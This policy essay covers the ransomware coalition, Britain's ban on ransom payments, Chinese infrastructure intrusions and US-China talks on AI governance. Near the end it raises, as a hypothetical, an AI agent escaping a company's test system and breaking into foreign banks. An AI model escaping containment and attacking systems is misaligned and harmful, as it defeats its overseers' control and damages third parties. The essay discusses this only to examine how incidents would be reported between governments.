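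At CSIS, Koh distinguished insurance for the damage from insurance for the ransom. Insurers can reward good security with lower premiums on the first kind, while the second sends money straight to criminals. He said a Singaporean government agency had asked its insurer to remove ransom cover, expecting a cheaper policy, but the insurer raised the premium. Koh concluded that the company had calculated that paying criminals costs less than rebuilding systems. If so, insurers who stop covering ransoms will have to charge more for the remaining cover, at least until customers can recover faster.

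The coalition only partly agreed with Neuberger. At the 2024 summit, 39 of the 68 members, along with eight insurance bodies, endorsed guidance that advises victims to consider their options before paying. A year later, 67 of 74 members endorsed guidance on supply-chain security, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Members seem much more willing to endorse guidance on good security practice than guidance on ransom payments, even when it is only advisory.

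### The British ban

The strictest rule so far is one that Britain, which co-leads the CRI's policy work, plans to put into its own law. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban would include hospitals, schools and local councils, and the announcement mentions no exception for emergencies. The plan goes well beyond the 2023 statement. It also covers attacks that involve only stolen data, and organisations that break the rule would be fined, according to Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*.

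Private companies outside critical infrastructure may still pay ransoms. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. The government had planned to make victims notify officials before paying, so that it could block payments to sanctioned criminals. Martin (2026) reported in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government's announcement left this out. Parliament still has to pass the measures.

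Whether the ban deters attackers depends on whether they know which companies it covers. The government will tell infrastructure companies that they are covered but, for security reasons, won't publish the list. A gang that can't tell whether a company may pay has little reason to avoid it. Many gangs attack whatever they can get into anyway. For this reason, some participants in a workshop that RUSI held in early 2025 for security chiefs, insurers, lawyers and officials doubted that a ban would reduce attacks much. They also estimated that British victims were a single-digit percentage of the world's total. If the figure is 5 percent and the ban covers a fifth of those victims, perfect compliance would rule out payment by 1 percent of victims worldwide.

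That arithmetic favors coordination, since a ban across dozens of countries would take away far more of the gangs' income. The CRI is an obvious place to arrange one, but Lewis reported that its members were reluctant to endorse a full ban. They may learn from the British experiment first. South Korea led a CRI project comparing national ransomware laws, and the 2025 summit statement singled out the British proposals for study.

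### Why the figures don't form a trend

Officials and companies have published plenty of numbers on ransomware. The main ones measure different things:

| Period | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | More than 6,500 attacks | World | Neuberger |
| Mid-2022 to mid-2023 | $1.3 billion paid | US organisations | US government estimate |
| 2023 | 46 percent of attacks | Share that hit the United States | Neuberger |
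| 2023 | More than $1 billion paid | World | Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company |
| January–September 2025 | More than 5,700 cases | World | Teo |

The first and last rows may not be comparable, because neither speaker explained how the cases were counted. If the first row covers three full years, it averages about 2,200 attacks a year, while Teo's figure is equivalent to 7,600 a year, about three and a half times as many. Many public counts rely on websites where gangs name victims who haven't paid. When more victims refuse to pay, which is a success against ransomware, those lists get longer even if the number of attacks stays the same.

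The payment figures are also inconsistent, because the US estimate is higher than the global one for an overlapping period. The most likely explanation is that Chainalysis counts only payments to wallets it has linked to criminals, so its global total is a minimum. The 46 percent figure has a different weakness, because it depends on how many attacks other countries record. Jamila Ade said at CSIS that victims in Nigeria report little or nothing.

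Most of the evidence still suggests that attacks increased during Neuberger's time in office. She told the CSIS audience that attacks rose 45 percent worldwide in the first half of 2023 compared with a year earlier. In September 2024 Laura Galante, a senior US intelligence official, said they had nearly doubled in two years. Payments may have followed a different trend, since Zorz wrote in December 2026 that they had been falling for some time.

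### What the coalition can take credit for

Supporters point to police operations. Investigators from several countries broke up the Hive ransomware gang in January 2023, and American, Dutch and German officials discussed the operation at that year's summit, along with Genesis, a market for stolen login details, and Bitzlato, a cryptocurrency exchange. Koh cited Hive as an example of what governments with different powers can do together. But police in these countries had worked together long before the CRI existed, and none of the speakers at CSIS identified anything in the Hive case that depended on it. Lewis credits the coalition with "joint disruption actions" but doesn't name one. The most recent police operation was against a gang called KillSec on 30 September 2026, according to Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026).

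Between the 2024 and 2025 summits, five member countries asked for help through the coalition's online portal, according to the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025). That is very few for 74 members, who had promised in 2023 to help any member whose government or essential services were attacked. Some governments probably call their closest allies directly instead, and companies can't use the portal. The task force is now looking for a better way to deliver help.

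A fair test would need data that the coalition doesn't publish. It could record how long members take to answer a request to seize a server or freeze an account, and compare this with how long they took before joining and how long non-members take. It could also report how much ransom money members froze because of tips from other members. Comparing the number of attacks before and after a country joins would be less reliable, partly because some governments join after a bad attack and partly because training improves reporting, which raises the numbers. RUSI has been working with Germany on a framework to help members judge which countermeasures work.

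The most telling assessment so far is the steering committee's own summary of the October 2025 summit, in which it wrote that "despite our best efforts, we are failing to deter or degrade ransomware actors". Officials rarely write this about a project they run. A year earlier, Neuberger had called the CRI the largest and most successful cyber partnership in the world. Teo told the same summit that open membership had been fundamental to the coalition's effectiveness, although she also wanted it to grow "stronger, and not just larger".

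The committee's sentence is about ransomware as a whole, and attacks might have been worse without the coalition. It still counts against the idea that training and goodwill would be enough to shrink the space in which criminals work. After the second summit, Lostri's *Keeping Up With Ransomware* (2022) had already observed that the initiative seemed to struggle to prevent attacks. An exercise held alongside the 2025 summit found "serious gaps" between the cooperation that governments and companies want and what they have, according to *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST proposed an international coalition in 2021 and works closely with the CRI, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the gaps.

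The committee promised to "move from words to action", but the next summit, on 16 October 2026, ended without the usual published statement. Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso called this a break with previous meetings and questioned whether the coalition still had the momentum to meet the threat. The American role had already shrunk by 2025, and Singapore hosted again in 2026. Lewis had expected the coalition to survive a loss of American interest because he considered it self-sustaining, but he thought Washington would lose influence by stepping back.

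The lack of a communiqué could also have an innocent explanation, because officials who share police intelligence may work better without having to negotiate one. The 2026 summit was closed to the public, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI) Summit 2026*, but so was most of the founding meeting. Still, outsiders lose the yearly account from which they learned about the five requests for help. Membership growth, the coalition's easiest success to measure, has also slowed. IST (2025) counted 76 members in December 2025, and there were still 76 in November 2026.

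## Cooperation with allies and competition with China over AI

The CRI's members had a common enemy in ransomware gangs. It is harder to organise cooperation on AI that way, because the United States and China both want to lead in AI and each worries about what the other would do with that lead.

Neuberger's work with allies began with cybersecurity. In November 2021, a month after the CRI first met, she spent three days in Brussels. According to the White House, she discussed cyber and emerging technology with EU officials and recommended ways for NATO allies to deter and respond to cyberattacks. NATO had recently adopted its first new cyber defence policy in seven years, with strong American support, but the White House described her part in the talks as consultation.

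In VOA's *White House Hopes to Lead Global Charge in 'Promise, Peril'*, an interview from November 2023, Neuberger said American leadership on AI norms mattered because the United States was a committed democracy and the technology was both promising and dangerous. Her reasoning may persuade other democracies to trust American rules, but it gives China little reason to follow them. Biden and Xi Jinping had just met, and she reported "very good discussions" about a working group on guardrails for AI, which the two presidents had committed to. She also helped craft Biden's executive order on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024).

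The administration also built an intelligence partnership with Japan and South Korea to investigate North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, which help pay for its missiles. Neuberger described the partnership in Route Fifty's *'I do not have confidence' that US infrastructure is cyber-secure*. Outside the CRI, she does not seem to have negotiated any agreement on AI between governments herself.

Neuberger spoke to The Record in Munich in February 2025, after she had left office and the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a powerful model that needed far fewer specialised chips than its rivals. She said American export controls had made progress harder for China but had also pushed its engineers to be more inventive. She thought data deserved more attention than chips, and cited Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer whose millions of cameras around the world produce images that can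 train facial recognition models. She did not say how much of that footage reaches Chinese developers.

Neuberger called the rivalry with China a "competition for the future of the world order", and said democracies had to use AI in ways that kept the trust of their citizens and allies. She gave the example of the NSA, which lost the confidence of the public and of American technology companies after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. The technology had moved faster than the law and the government's explanations.

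### Salt Typhoon and the case for deterrence

Neuberger set out her case on China most fully in "China Is Winning the Cyberwar," published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025. Her main example was Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies that she attributes to China. China denies responsibility. The hackers exploited flaws in firewalls and other security products, and used passwords stolen in unrelated thefts. Once inside, they took over legitimate programs to keep their access and moved between companies through devices they had already compromised. They could copy conversations and track American intelligence officers and police. Neuberger thinks officials will almost certainly never learn how much access the hackers gained.

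Salt Typhoon was mainly espionage. Neuberger also described Chinese malware that showed little sign of gathering intelligence in American energy, water, pipeline and transport systems. The intruders gained control of the equipment and then remained inactive. She infers that China is preparing for sabotage in a crisis, for example to delay American forces heading to defend Taiwan. This inference is fairly strong for a small waterworks, which has few secrets worth stealing, but weaker for a telephone network, where a spy and a saboteur would want the same access.

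Neuberger thinks China is ahead partly because it can monitor its own networks. The filters that Beijing built to censor the internet can also catch malicious code before it reaches a power station. American infrastructure belongs to thousands of private companies, and the government often can't monitor their networks without consent. She gives no evidence of how often the Chinese filters stop a skilled intruder.

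She would start with defence, because a president can't credibly threaten retaliation without knowing whether the country could withstand a counterattack. She wants the government and infrastructure owners to build "digital twins" of several hundred of the most sensitive systems. These are virtual copies that use live data from the real equipment, so engineers can simulate attacks without disrupting service. The Energy Department could start with the electricity grid. She also wants the United States to develop the means to hit military assets that China needs in a crisis, and to declare that even planting malware in certain civilian systems crosses a red line.

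In her Foreign Affairs essay, Neuberger called traditional diplomacy "a weak tool to manage cyberwarfare", because China can deny what its hackers do. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 to stop hackers from stealing intellectual property for commercial gain, but she says China soon broke the agreement. Xi later promised Biden not to interfere in the 2024 American elections, though she does not say whether he kept his promise.

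She was more speculative in a 2025 lecture at Stanford. According to *Event Recap*, from CISAC, the university's centre for international security, she suggested studying whether the United States should threaten China with commercial espionage in return. She also raised the idea of letting companies hack back at ransomware gangs under regulation. That idea is in some tension with her work on the CRI, since a company that retaliates against a hijacked computer could damage a system in an allied country, such as a hospital's server in Germany.

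OODA Loop's *Competing with China in Cyberspace* objects to relying on offence on the grounds that American cyber operations can't compel China to stop activities it considers essential. Neuberger's aim is narrower in that her red lines concern sabotage more than ordinary spying. But by her own account, China has already crossed the line she wants to draw. Washington would have to retaliate for malware already in place, set a deadline for removing it, or accept that the warning applies only to new intrusions. A deadline would be difficult to enforce because, as she notes, it is hard to prove an intruder has gone.

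### What she means by winning, and who employs her

The same month as the essay, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced that Neuberger was joining as a senior adviser (Axios, 2025). In June 2026 she became a general partner and the firm's first head of global affairs. Co-founder Ben Horowitz said in Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026) that the firm needed relationships with governments and had nobody with connections like hers. The firm invests in AI, defence and cybersecurity companies, so it stands to profit if allied governments buy American technology.

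In her announcement for a16z, Neuberger argued that the United States and its allies should "build on a common technology foundation". She said allies no longer want simply to buy American products and would prefer joint ventures and shared production. She also worried about the spread of Chinese open models, although she admitted that their market share depends on how it is measured. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, she defined winning as having the technology that the rest of the world chooses to use, not just the best model.

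The job doesn't explain all of this, because she was already talking about allies' trust when she spoke in Munich, months before she joined the firm. Her view of Biden's executive order has changed more. In 2023 she called it "game-changing" and told VOA that the country had to manage AI's perils to enjoy its promise. In 2026 she implied to Axios that the order had focused on AI's risks and effectively ignored its benefits. She may have had doubts all along, since a serving official has to defend her president's policy, but her later view is also that of her new partners, who had fallen out with Biden over the order.

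### A rule against disrupting infrastructure

In a February 2026 interview with the Indian magazine The Week, *The India stack is a real strength in AI*, Neuberger predicted that cyber conflict would become "machine against machine", too fast for a human defender to make each decision. She concluded that countries should concentrate on international rules against disrupting each other's critical infrastructure. The magazine introduced her as a Stanford fellow; she was also advising Andreessen Horowitz at the time.

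The voluntary United Nations norm that Biden cited to Putin after the Colonial Pipeline attack already covers this. Under its 2015 wording, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public.

A new rule would be worth having only if it covered something the old one leaves open, and the most obvious gap is dormant malware. A state that plants code in a foreign power grid and never activates it can argue that it has damaged nothing, and Neuberger's essay is largely about that case. A new rule could forbid planting such code, list the systems that are off limits, and require a state to respond within a fixed time when another reports an intrusion. It could also hold governments responsible for attacks their AI agents carry out, even if no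 official chose the target. Neuberger did not go into this detail in The Week.

Checking compliance would be much harder than writing the rule. Inspectors can count missiles without making them useless, but a hacking tool loses most of its value once the other side has seen it. Neuberger's essay gives the example of Ukraine, which strengthened its grid after Russia caused blackouts there years before the full invasion of 2022. No government is likely to show inspectors its hacking tools, so most of the evidence would have to come from the victims.

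Victims could supply some of the evidence. An operator with a digital twin might notice a valve behaving strangely, and investigators could then look for intruders. The investigators would still have to show which state sent the intruders, perhaps by revealing intelligence sources. A panel of experts from several countries could review the evidence, but it couldn't force a government to hand over anything secret. The rule would be easiest to apply to waterworks and similar systems, where there is little to spy on, and hardest to apply to telecommunications.

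A ban that protects only civilian systems would also bind the United States. Neuberger's plan to threaten Chinese military assets is compatible with such a ban. But she points out that American bases depend on civilian power, water and communications. Chinese bases presumably do too, so each side would have a reason to call the other's grid a military target.

### Keeping humans in military decisions

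Neuberger told The Week that democracies such as India and the United States want a human in the loop when armed forces use AI, but that international agreements on this "don't yet exist". This was slightly overstated, since Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But she was right about drones, targeting and most other military uses of AI, where the United States and China had agreed on nothing comparable.

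Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further, agreeing in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account fits Xi's call at the summit to keep the technology under human control, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

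Bessent also spoke of "major" military actions, and the scope of the agreement depends on that word. An officer who approves the launch of a hundred drones is involved in the decision, even if software then picks every target. An automated cyberattack on a port might not count as major until the port stops working. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a person approved a strike, because the records are secret and a government could write them afterwards. The agreement may still restrain both armies if their commanders fear losing control of their own weapons, because each side would then have a reason to comply even without inspections.

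### Washington's objection to global standards

The Trump administration doubts that worldwide AI rules are useful. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that it was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. He was open to coordinating with other countries on particular harms, such as cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

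A good argument for this approach is that governments that would never agree on what AI should be allowed to say may still agree that nobody should use it to shut down a hospital. A narrow agreement is also quicker to write and easier to abandon if it fails. In a global body, rivals have a say in the rules, and the administration complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Neuberger's ransomware coalition, which addresses a single problem through voluntary commitments, is fairly close to what Helberg describes.

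The administration has since produced something similar with China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test system and started breaking into foreign banks, the company's government might say nothing for days while it worked out what had happened. Without agreed thresholds, the other government couldn't call that silence a breach of the agreement.

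### Negotiating with everyone

The United Nations offers the alternative. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 members. A panel of 40 experts presented the first report meant to give them a common scientific basis. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes the meeting and the report.

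For most countries, a forum like this may be the only way to influence the technology. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Those countries still suffer the cyberattacks and deepfakes. They may believe an assessment from experts of many nationalities more readily than one from Washington or Beijing. A forum that includes China can at least ask it to accept obligations, which a group of American allies can't do.

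So far the process has produced evidence and discussion. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise their findings. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent only working-level officials, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. Participants in a Brookings discussion later that month doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open models.

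Helberg's approach leads to a similar result. Neuberger wants international norms, which the Trump administration mostly resists, but she has less faith than the UN's supporters in negotiating them with China. The record since 2015 gives some support to her doubts about agreements where cheating is profitable and easy to deny, such as those on commercial espionage. It is weaker evidence about agreements on incident reporting or human control of weapons, which a government may have selfish reasons to keep.

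### Whether shared technology makes allies safer

The administration has turned the idea of a common foundation into a coalition. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by the following summer. China has founded a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. Kazakhstan joined both. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they could not belong to both camps, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The report was based on a draft that Reuters had seen, and it was not clear whether or when the department would send the letter.

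Neuberger wants other countries to choose American technology without being made to give up the alternative. Allies have reason to hesitate. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to leading American models. Companies usually run such models on their own computers and offer them as a service, so a decision in Washington can cut off a hospital or ministry in another country overnight.

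With open-weight models, which are China's speciality, the developer publishes the numerical values that the model learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. Nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on a user's machine. Participants in the Brookings discussion said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive, or were mixing the two. These firms still depend on the developer for the next version, and Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to some of China's best models. The firms also have to trust a system whose behaviour they can test but not fully understand.

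Salt Typhoon showed the risk of shared technology from any country. The hackers got in partly through security products, and when many companies use the same product, one flaw can expose them all. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited a single flaw in Microsoft's cloud services to read the email of senior officials. But the supplier of a shared system can also send every customer the same fix, and allied governments can compare what they see. Whether a country benefits overall probably depends less on the supplier's nationality than on whether the country's own engineers can inspect the system, repair it and keep it running during a dispute.

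The joint production Neuberger recommends could give allies that ability if it includes the knowledge and the right to operate the technology on their own, which local assembly of American products would not provide. She has also praised India for developing small models for jobs such as diagnosing crop disease, on top of its public systems for identity and payments. A country that can do this is a better partner for the United States, but it also needs American companies less.

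### The price of excluding China

The case for excluding China is clearest for advanced chips, because China can't train models on chips it doesn't receive. Bessent said in November 2026 that the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier product. He said Chinese customers had ordered few of them while the country built its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. His account is consistent with both parts of Neuberger's remark in Munich. The controls seem to hold China back, but they also give it a reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

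The benefit of excluding China from safety rules is less certain. Bessent said that hackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Rules that only American allies sign don't bind the developers of those models, and anyone can download the open ones. If a model is unusually good at hacking power stations, its developer may know best how to detect its use, and foreign governments will want that information quickly.

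Separation could also weaken deterrence. In her Stanford lecture, Neuberger cited three ways to prevent attacks that the political scientist Joseph Nye had described: strong defences, the threat of punishment, and "entanglement", where countries avoid conflict because they depend on each other. If China relied on none of the technology that America's allies use, it would lose less by attacking that technology. But a country can also exploit another's dependence, as China did when it used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs.

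The United States pursued both cooperation and competition over AI within a week in November 2026. It joined eight partners in a pact to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, on the same trip that produced his agreement with Xi on military decisions. Bessent said US-China competition would not affect that agreement.
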